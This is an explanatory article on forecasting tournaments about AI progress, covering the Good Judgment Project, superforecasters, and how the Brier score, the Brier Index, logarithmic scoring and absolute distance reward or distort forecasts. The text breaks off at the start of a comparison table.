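# Forecasting tournaments on AI progress: how human forecasters are scored with the Brier score and absolute distance

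## What is a forecasting tournament, and why use one to study judgement about AI?

A forecasting tournament is a study or contest in which many people forecast the same questions about the future and are scored once the answers are known. Psychologists developed the method mostly on questions about politics and economics. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used it to study how well people foresee the speed of AI progress, the abilities AI systems will have by a given year, and the harm they might do. Most of the scoring uses two simple measures. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Absolute distance is the same difference without the squaring, and a lower score is better on both measures.

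Most public claims about the future are too vague to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that a forecaster who seems wrong can always reply that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Vagueness also misleads people who act on forecasts. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave an invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Arguments about AI are often vague in the same way. If two people who disagree sharply use words like "soon" and "could", both can claim years later to have been right. A tournament makes each of them write down a number beforehand, which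 can then be scored.

### How a tournament runs

Organisers first write a question and rules that specify what counts, by what date, and whose account will settle it. For example, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which forecasters had to estimate, on 1 September 2011, how likely it was that government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. The rules defined "lethal" as at least one civilian death.

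Each forecaster then gives a probability and may change it at any time until the question closes. On this question, the best performers began at roughly 20%, the share of earlier four-month periods that had seen such a clash, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. Each person's score is an average over days as well as questions, so forecasters score better if they are accurate early.

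Forecasting tournaments pose dozens or hundreds of questions because nobody can tell from a single one who forecasts well. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a question that resolved as yes after a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on 11 December. The coast guard had caught him working illegally in South Korean waters. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

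That was a binary question, which has a yes-or-no answer that organisers code as 1 or 0. Forecasters answered it with a probability. Most questions in the IARPA tournament were binary, though some offered three to five possible outcomes and others were conditional, asking whether one event would follow if another happened. The answer to a numerical question is a quantity or a date, such as the price of oil on a certain day or the best score on a test at year's end. A forecaster may give one number, or several that mark out a range, known as a quantile forecast. Organisers can turn a numerical question into a binary one by setting a threshold, such as asking whether oil will cost more than $100. This makes scoring easier but loses information, since a person who expects $99 and a person who expects $40 may both put a low probability on yes.

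Organisers also combine everyone's answers into an aggregate forecast, usually the median, and score it the same way as an individual's. Individual errors partly cancel, so the aggregate tends to beat most of the forecasters in it. When IARPA (2017) released its tournament data, it highlighted the finding that an average of forecasts from the people with the best records outperformed individuals.

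However, averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates why with an example. A coin is drawn at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters each estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a flip land heads and correctly answers 2/3. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the best combined answer. But if they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right answer is 4/5, while the average of their forecasts is still 2/3. Statisticians therefore often "extremise" an aggregate, pushing it towards 0 or 1. How far to push depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

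### The IARPA tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already tested political experts in a study published in 2005. The 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity, there were no public winners, and they had no incentive to do their best. Tetlock and colleagues contrast this with the IARPA tournament, which was designed to find out how good forecasts could get.

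It ran from 2011 to 2015 under an IARPA programme. The programme's page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, describes it as an attempt to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by drawing out, weighting and combining many people's judgements. Five university-based teams competed on more than 500 questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won every year. It began the first year with 2,246 volunteer forecasters. All held at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men and about three quarters were US citizens. They received $150 for taking part that year, whatever their accuracy, and could see their rank on a leaderboard.

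The project randomly assigned these volunteers to different training and ways of working, so the tournament was also an experiment. In Year 1, some received no training and others received one of two modules of about 45 minutes. "Probability training" taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. "Scenario training" taught them to imagine a wider range of futures. Some volunteers forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's answers, some discussed the questions on a website in teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market. For Year 2, the project kept probability training, dropped scenario training, and added five elite teams of 12 people each, made up of the top 2% from Year 1.

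The mean Brier scores below are for Year 2 and exclude the prediction markets. They use the 0-to-2 scale, and halving them converts them to the 0-to-1 scale common for yes-or-no questions.

| Condition in Year 2 | Basis of assignment | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | Random | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | Random | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
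| Team, no training | Random | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | Random | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | Top 2% in Year 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, 45 minutes of training improved the score in the middle of a question's life from 0.39 to 0.36, a modest gain but a striking one for so little instruction. Teamwork without training improved it from 0.39 to 0.32. The advantage was larger in the last week, when untrained teams scored 0.16 and untrained individuals scored 0.26. Training helped teams less, and in the first week trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones.

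Mellers and colleagues (2014) tested two other explanations for the benefits of training and teamwork. Because forecasters chose their own questions, the researchers also compared scores standardised within each question, and trained forecasters and team members still scored better. Both benefits also remained after the researchers accounted for how late people forecast and how often they updated. Mellers and colleagues (2019) report that the benefit of teams recurred in all four years of the tournament.

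Tetlock and colleagues give rounder figures for the gains: about 10% from training, about 10% from teams and prediction markets, and a further 35% from better aggregation compared with a plain average. They credit another 10% or so of the project's lead over rival programmes to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. The figures for training and for teams and prediction markets come from comparing randomly assigned groups. The recruitment figure comes from comparing the project's volunteers with those of other programmes, who may have differed in many ways. The aggregation figure hardly depends on who was in which group, because statisticians can run two formulas on the same forecasts and compare the results.

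The project's winning formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a record of accuracy or effort. It then combined the forecasters' odds and raised the result to a power that statisticians estimated from data. For example, a combined forecast of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Raising those odds to an illustrative power of 1.5 gives about 3.6 to 1, or a forecast of 78%. The project's best aggregates were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

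### Superforecasters

Members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters. The word now means a person selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually someone from the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament. In the middle weeks of a question, the elite teams' score was about a third lower than that of trained ordinary teams (0.19 against 0.28), and in the last week it was less than half that of the ordinary teams.

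This is the largest gap between groups in the table and the hardest to interpret, because the project chose superforecasters for their results and then changed their surroundings. They had talented colleagues and a flattering title. They also worked far harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The Year 2 design had no group of equally strong performers who kept working alone, so its scores can't separate the effect of talent from the effect of colleagues. Tetlock and colleagues listed as open questions how superforecasters would have done without the label, and how ordinary forecasters would have done with a similar one. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly found and partly made.

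Picking people from the top of a leaderboard also means picking some who were lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants. When the field included some extremely accurate forecasters, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate person. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones scored better because their errors happened to lean toward the actual outcomes. The model is crude because it assumes that people make independent errors, when they actually read the same news. Luck alone also can't explain the superforecasters' results, because they did well again in a second year. Aldous notes that such doubts about selection don't weaken the case for training.

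### Why AI is a hard case

All this evidence comes from world affairs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, reviewed the project and found that the questions mostly concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. IARPA had also chosen them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about forecasts of advanced AI. AI Impacts would still apply the methods to AI, arguing that people often call a political situation unprecedented when past frequencies turn out to be a good guide to it. That is a fair reason to copy superforecasters' habits, but it doesn't establish that their forecasts about AI deserve more trust than those of domain experts, whom organisers invite for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record.

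The forecasters in the South China Sea example could start from a known rate of about 20%, but there is no such rate for the first AI system that can run a research laboratory. A forecaster has to pick a loose comparison, perhaps the spread of electricity or the last few years of AI test scores, and that choice can largely determine the forecast.

Progress in AI is also difficult to measure. Questions about it often refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare their systems. Once the leading systems solve nearly all the problems, the benchmark is saturated, and further progress no longer raises the score. The benchmark's maintainers may also replace faulty problems while a question is still open, so that predictions made about the original test are scored using results from the revised one.

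Many of the most important questions also concern events that may be decades away, and AI Impacts notes that even political events become much harder to predict beyond about two years. Until such questions resolve, forecasts can't be scored and forecasters can't learn from the results. Researchers make do with short-range questions on related topics, or measure how far a person's forecast is from another forecast, such as the crowd's median. The second method measures only agreement with that other forecast, which may itself be wrong.

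A well-written question can deal with some of this in advance. Here is an invented one, with its settling rule:

> **Question.** Will an AI system score 90% or more on Benchmark B, a set of 500 unpublished mathematics problems, before 1 January 2028?
>
> **Settling rule.** The answer is yes if the maintainers' public leaderboard lists a score of at least 90% at the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC), and the maintainers ran the test themselves. The score must be on the version of the benchmark in use when this question opened. If the maintainers withdraw or change that version, the highest score they had already verified on it decides the answer. In all other cases the answer is no.

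Most of the rule is meant to prevent disputes. A developer may test its own system under more generous conditions than the maintainers would allow, and without the clause about versions, a correction to the benchmark could leave the question with no agreed answer. The same rule would work for a numerical question about the highest verified score on that date. No such rule can ensure that a score of 90% on Benchmark B means what a reader may think it means, for instance that AI can do a mathematician's job.

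Researchers have applied the method to AI in several ways. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and domain experts forecast the same questions about threats to humanity, including AI, and tried to persuade one another. Other tournaments have asked what scores AI systems would reach on named benchmarks by named dates. Surveys have asked AI researchers to predict future AI abilities, and the dates for some of those predictions have since passed. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, reports that the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions once, in mid-2024.

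## How is the Brier score computed, and what does it reward?

To compute the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecast, as a probability between 0 and 1, and let o be the outcome: 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each question scores (p − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the mean over all N questions:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, for complete certainty in the right answer every time, to 1, for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Because errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples the penalty.

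### Two scales

The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula in this form, which differs from the original. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a way to check rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he squared the error on every possible outcome and added the squares. A 70% chance of rain is also a 30% chance of no rain, so on a wet day the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, and on a dry day it scores 0.98. With two outcomes, both errors are always the same size, so Brier's version gives exactly double the binary score and runs from 0 to 2.

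The longer sum is useful when a question has more than two possible answers. GJ Open, the public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, gives an example with three options in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A forecaster gives them 60%, 10% and 30%, and the first one happens, so the score is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.26. A forecaster who knows nothing and splits the probability evenly over K options scores 1 − 1/K, according to *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters. That is 0.5 for two options, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five.

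This sum ignores the order of the options. If the options are price ranges for oil, a forecaster who puts 100% on the range next to the correct one scores as badly as one who puts 100% on the range furthest away. GJ Open uses a modified rule for questions with ordered options.

Both scales are in use, and authors often write "Brier score" without saying which one they mean. The Good Judgment Project's papers use the 0-to-2 scale, as does *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which describes a later IARPA tournament. A score of 0.25 on the binary scale is 0.50 on the 0-to-2 scale, so a reader who misses the difference will think one group of forecasters did twice as badly as another that did equally well. The project's leaders, Mellers and colleagues, mixed the two scales in a 2019 chapter, where they score a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power in Syria. They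 write out the two-part sum but give the binary scores, 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he was ousted. The correct sums are 0.32 and 0.72.

A score above 1 must be on the 0-to-2 scale. Otherwise, the quickest way to identify the scale is to check what a 50% forecast scores. Scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale unless noted otherwise.

### Why an honest forecast does best

Under many ways of grading weather forecasts, forecasters could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by saying what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what they believe.

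Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another public forecasting site, gives the example of a score equal to the probability a forecaster put on the right answer, where higher is better. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and expects a score of 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% expects 0.80, and one who says 0% would do better still. This score is one minus the absolute distance, so absolute distance has the same flaw on yes-or-no questions.

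The Brier score passes the test, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out gives p² − 2pq + q, which is the same as

> (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

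The forecaster can change only p, which appears only in the first term. That term is zero when the forecaster reports honestly (p = q) and positive otherwise, so any other report makes the expected score worse. This makes the Brier score "strictly" proper, a property that *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains for clinical researchers. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same whatever the forecaster reports.

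A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% or 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Small departures add little to the expected score, only 0.0025 for reporting 75%, but their combined effect can be measurable. When Mellers and colleagues rounded superforecasters' predictions to the nearest ten percentage points, which moves each forecast by at most five points, accuracy fell significantly.

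The same algebra shows that a forecaster with no special insight should give the event's long-run frequency every time. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his 0-to-2 scale, the best score possible for a constant forecast, while a constant 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Brier advised forecasters without skill to give the long-run frequency of rain, and warned that anyone who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

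However, the proof covers a single forecast by someone who wants the lowest expected score, and tournaments can violate both conditions. Many tournaments rank forecasters against one another. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a forecaster opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she is answering, so that she looks better by comparison.

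Averaging over days can also break the guarantee. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on each of two days, and the question closes as soon as it happens. The chance of a yes is 36%. If the event happens on the first day, that day's forecast makes up the whole score, but if the question stays open for a second day, the first forecast counts for only half. The first forecast therefore carries extra weight in some of the cases where the answer is yes. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is about 47%, above the honest 36%. GJ Open averages over the days on which a forecaster had a forecast standing, and normally closes questions when the event occurs, so its scores can have this problem. Metaculus avoids it by averaging over the full scheduled life of a question, with a score of zero for any days left after an early answer.

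### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Researchers split the Brier score into parts because a forecaster can't tell from a single number what they are doing wrong. Suppose someone gives ten events an 80% chance and another ten a 20% chance. Six of the first ten happen, and one of the second ten.

Of the ten events forecast at 80%, the six that happened score 0.04 each and the four that didn't score 0.64 each, for a total of 2.80. Of the ten forecast at 20%, the one that happened scores 0.64 and the other nine score 0.04 each, for a total of 1.00. Dividing the combined total of 3.80 by the twenty questions gives a Brier score of 0.19.

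Seven of the twenty events happened, so the overall frequency, or base rate, is 35%. The table compares each group's observed frequency with the forecast and then with the base rate.

| Forecast | Events that happened | Gap from forecast, squared | Gap from base rate, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 of 10 (60%) | (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 0.35)² = 0.0625 |
| 20% | 1 of 10 (10%) | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 0.35)² = 0.0625 |
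| Average | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.025 | 0.0625 |

The average gap from the forecast measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Perfect calibration gives 0, and this forecaster's error is 0.025. The average gap from the base rate measures discrimination, which is how far the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Higher is better here, so it comes off the score. The last part is uncertainty: the base rate times its complement, or 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. It depends only on the questions. Together:

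> 0.19 = 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2275

Mellers and colleagues use the same formula but call discrimination "resolution" and uncertainty "variability".

If this forecaster had kept the same two groups but said 60% and 10%, their calibration error would have been zero and their score would have been 0.165. To get a much lower score, they would need to find out more about the individual questions.

Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill. Anyone who had said 35% to all twenty questions would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.2275, without distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0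 and the second 0.25.

In the Good Judgment Project, training, teamwork and membership of an elite team each improved both calibration and discrimination. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to discrimination. Calibration was good overall, but every group was somewhat overconfident, and calibration was worst when people claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The researchers attribute this to a lack of updating. By the formula above, people who say 100% and are right 70% of the time score 0.30 on average, whereas they would have scored 0.21 by saying 70%.

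*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster who is good at telling which events will happen can score well while being overconfident, which matters to anyone weighing a probability against costs. The forecaster in the worked case scored better than the perfectly calibrated person who always said 35%. But suppose an official will pay for a safeguard only if the risk is above 70%. When this forecaster says 80%, the official pays, although events the forecaster put at 80% have happened only 60% of the time.

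With so few questions, though, even that 60% is unreliable. If a forecaster correctly gave ten independent events an 80% chance each, six or fewer would still happen about 12% of the time. Telling overconfidence from bad luck takes many forecasts at each probability, and most people make too few. Researchers therefore group similar forecasts into bins, but then the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

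Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the formulas for decomposing the Brier score suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Tournament questions cover many topics and time spans, and forecasters update their answers along the way. If a set mixes questions about benchmark scores, chip exports and new laws, its base rate depends on which questions the organisers wrote. A forecaster can get credit for discrimination just by knowing that new laws usually take longer than a year.

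### What a given score means

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so anyone who scores higher would have done better by giving that answer to every question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time. That person scores 0.16, or 0.32 on the project's scale, which AI Impacts places at roughly the middle of the pack. Doug Lorch, the best superforecaster in Year 2, scored 0.14 on the project's scale, about what someone would get by always being 92% or 93% confident and right that often.

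In Year 2, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 on the 0-to-2 scale during the first week of a question. This was only slightly better than the 0.50 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

A low score may also mean only that the questions were easy. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a person who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. On questions as uncertain as a coin toss, even the best possible forecaster can expect no better than 0.25. Nearly everyone would get an excellent score on a list of questions about whether some dramatic AI breakthrough will come within a month. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which used forecasts from GJ Open, avoided comparing raw Brier scores because people there choose their own questions and could pick easy ones.

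One remedy is to report the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a simple baseline. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. In the worked case, always predicting 35% scores 0.2275, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.2275, or about 16%. This comparison is unfair to the forecaster because the baseline uses the base rate, which nobody knows until all the questions have resolved. When forecasters have answered different questions, organisers also need to adjust for difficulty.

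### The Brier Index

Squared probabilities mean little to most people. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, began reporting results there as a Brier Index instead. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

> Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The square root undoes the squaring, and subtracting from one makes higher scores better. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer gets 0%. When the institute introduced the index, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, which converts to 70.6% on the index. A forecaster who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't would get the same score.

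The index is written as a percentage, but it isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Kučinskas and colleagues note that a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%.

Switching to the index doesn't change the rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the root, and a lower average always gives a higher index. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses the index to test an AI forecaster, stresses the same order of steps. Taking the root of each question's score first could change the winner. Suppose one forecaster is off by 0.3 on both of two questions, and another is exactly right on one and off by 0.5 on the other. Their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.125, so the first forecaster wins. If we take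 the root for each question before averaging, their average errors are 0.3 and 0.25, so the second forecaster wins.

The index changes how large a gap between forecasters looks. Good Judgment reported in 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on ForecastBench questions drawn from forecasting platforms. It converted those figures back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, and described the AI system's error rate as about 50% larger. The 4.5-point lead sounds much smaller than the 50% difference in error, although both describe the same forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to prefer the 50% figure.

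The index is also not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that it was, then withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers objected. With a single question, the index is one minus the absolute distance, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0% or 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as questions are added. When they calculated the best report for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, it was very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores each AI system on hundreds of questions, so the flaw should matter little there. It would matter more in a small contest, or one where a single development could settle most of the questions.

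### The logarithmic score and rare events

The Brier score's best-known rival is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. The main difference is in how the two treat confident mistakes. Here are the scores for a forecast of yes when the answer turns out to be no:

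| Forecast of yes | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% on a wrong answer adds less than 0.02 to the penalty under the Brier score, but 2.3 under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who was certain and wrong gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score and can never recover. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm and prevents infinite penalties by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* uses the Brier score, partly because the logarithmic score would have required altering forecasts of 0% and 100%, which were not uncommon on GJ Open, and the researchers saw no good reason to prefer one alteration over another.

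Satopää and colleagues point out that a forecaster who outscores another under one proper rule may not do so under a different one. The choice of rule didn't affect the Good Judgment Project's main findings. Mellers and colleagues got the same results with the logarithmic score and with the spherical score, a third proper rule that penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the Brier score does.

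The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong forecast is (p − q)², which depends only on the distance between the two probabilities. Saying 10% when the true chance is 1% adds a penalty of 0.0081, the same as saying 59% when the true chance is 50%. But the first forecast overstates the risk tenfold, and anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would care far more about that mistake. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, calls the score flawed because in simple cases it gives the better score to the intuitively worse of two forecasts. For example, if an event has a true chance of 10%, a forecast of 0% has a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 25% (0.01 against 0.0225), even though it rules out something that happens one time in ten. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast of 0% would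 have an infinite expected penalty.

Suppose two people forecast fifty independent disasters, each with a true chance of 1%. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. There is about a 60% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the person who said 0.1% gets the better score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. No scoring rule can fix that, because the outcomes don't yet provide evidence that 0.1% was too low. The rules differ once a disaster does happen. The Brier scores on that question are 0.980 for the 1% forecast and 0.998 for the 0.1% forecast, a gap so small that a few ordinary questions elsewhere in the tournament could reverse it. The logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, a gap more than three times the logarithmic penalty for saying 50%.

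The small penalty also limits the damage from mistakes. If organisers settle one question wrongly, or a forecaster types 1% instead of 99%, the forecaster's Brier score worsens by at most 1 divided by the number of questions. Under logarithmic scoring, a single such error can decide the contest. The small penalty does little harm on questions with real uncertainty and a few months to run. But on a question about an AI catastrophe, a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1% will get nearly the same Brier score, whatever happens.

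## What does absolute distance measure, and when does it mislead?

Absolute distance is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, regardless of direction. For a yes-or-no question, it is |p − o|, with p and o defined as for the Brier score. A 70% forecast is off by 0.3 (30 percentage points) if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. For a quantity, it is |forecast − realised value|. A person who predicts a benchmark score of 60% when the best system reaches 72% is off by 12 percentage points. Statisticians call the average over many questions the mean absolute error.

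Absolute distance is easier to read than the Brier score, but on yes-or-no questions it favours forecasters who exaggerate their confidence. On numerical questions, it is a fair test only if forecasters know which kind of number to give.

### Why it rewards exaggeration

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the distance is 1 − p. Otherwise the distance is p. The expected distance is therefore

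> q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

The expected distance is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 2q, so its lowest point is at one end. If q is above one half, the slope is negative and the best report is 100%. If q is below one half, the best report is 0%. If q is exactly one half, every report gives the same expected distance. Absolute distance is therefore not a proper scoring rule. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets the proof as an exercise, and *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses absolute distance as an early example of a score that is not proper.

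A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected distance of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, 0.34 if they forecast 90%, and 0.30 if they forecast 100%, a drop of 0.04 for every ten points of exaggeration. Exaggerating reduces the expected distance by a larger proportion when the event is rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of 1% has an expected distance of about 0.02, and a forecast of 0% has an expected distance of 0.01.

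The flaw matters even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose ten events are each 70% likely and seven of them happen. Forecaster A predicts 70% for each event, and forecaster B predicts 100%.

| | Distance on the 7 that happened | Distance on the 3 that didn't | Mean distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says 70% | 0.3 each | 0.7 each | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| B says 100% | 0 each | 1 each | 0.30 | 0.30 |

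A stated the odds correctly and has the better Brier score, but B, who claimed certainty ten times and was wrong three times, has the better score on absolute distance. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help A catch up on absolute distance, because B's lead is in the expected score and isn't due to luck.

If all forecasters respond to the incentive, every forecast becomes 0% or 100%, and a forecaster's mean distance is the share of questions on which they were on the wrong side of 50%. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this share is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. An honest forecaster can't expect to do better by changing their forecast, but they can expect to do equally well with any other forecast on the same side of 50%.

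Researchers often use a cruder measure and count how many forecasts fall on the correct side of 50%. *Predicting replicability* compares prediction markets with surveys on whether 103 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The researchers counted a final market price of 50% or more as a prediction of success. The markets correctly predicted 75 outcomes and the surveys 68, a difference small enough to be chance. This measure ignores how confident either group was, since a market price of 51% counts the same as one of 95%.

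Absolute distance also fails to show the benefit of averaging people's probabilities. Suppose one person says 60%, another says 100%, and the event happens. Their distances are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. Their average forecast is 80%, which is also 0.2 from the outcome. The two figures always match on yes-or-no questions because the outcome is at one end of the scale, so every forecast falls on the same side of it. The two people's Brier scores average 0.08, while their combined forecast scores a better 0.04. A researcher who looked only at absolute distance would conclude that a crowd's mean forecast was no better than that of a member picked at random.

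### Why researchers still report it

A figure such as "off by 42 points on average" is easy to read but can mislead, since 42 points sounds like poor forecasting even though A's forecasts were as good as the uncertainty allowed. For a calibrated forecaster, q equals p, so the expected distance is 2p(1 − p), twice the expected Brier score of p(1 − p). On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, the two expected scores are identical.

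Reporting both measures therefore gives a rough check on confidence. If a fraction f of the events forecast at probability p happen, twice the Brier score minus the mean distance is (p − f)(2p − 1), which is positive when forecasts are too extreme and negative when they are too cautious. For A, twice the Brier score is 0.42, the same as the distance. For B, it is 0.60, double the distance of 0.30. The forecaster in the earlier example, who always said 80% or 20%, had a Brier score of 0.19 and a mean distance of 0.35. Twice 0.19 is 0.38, which suggests slight overconfidence. But that forecaster was clearly overconfident at 80% and too cautious at 20%, and the two errors partly cancelled. The check can miss problems that would show up in a table of how often events happened at each forecast probability.

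A few large misses also affect absolute distance less than they affect the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster is off by 10 points on three questions and by 90 points on a fourth. The fourth question accounts for 75% of the total distance but 96% of the total squared error. If organisers settled that question wrongly, absolute distance better reflects the forecaster's usual accuracy. But if the forecaster was recklessly sure of something false, the miss deserves the extra weight that squaring gives it.

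Paying forecasters according to absolute distance encourages them to report 0% or 100%. If a tournament pays them according to their Brier scores instead, researchers can calculate the distances afterwards without affecting what anyone reported. Ranking people by those distances avoids the incentive to report extremes, but B would still finish ahead of A.

### Which number should a forecaster give?

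Absolute distance works better for quantities, because the best forecast is then a sensible one, the median of what the forecaster believes. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below this value. Raising a forecast by one unit brings it one unit closer to every possible outcome above it and one unit further from every outcome below it. This reduces the expected distance as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so the forecaster should stop at the median.

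When forecasts are scored by squared distance instead of absolute distance, the best forecast is the mean rather than the median, because squaring gives large misses more weight. For example, if a forecaster thinks an AI system is equally likely to first pass some test in 2028, 2030 or 2044, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2034.

| Forecast | Expected absolute distance | Expected squared distance |
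|---|---|---|
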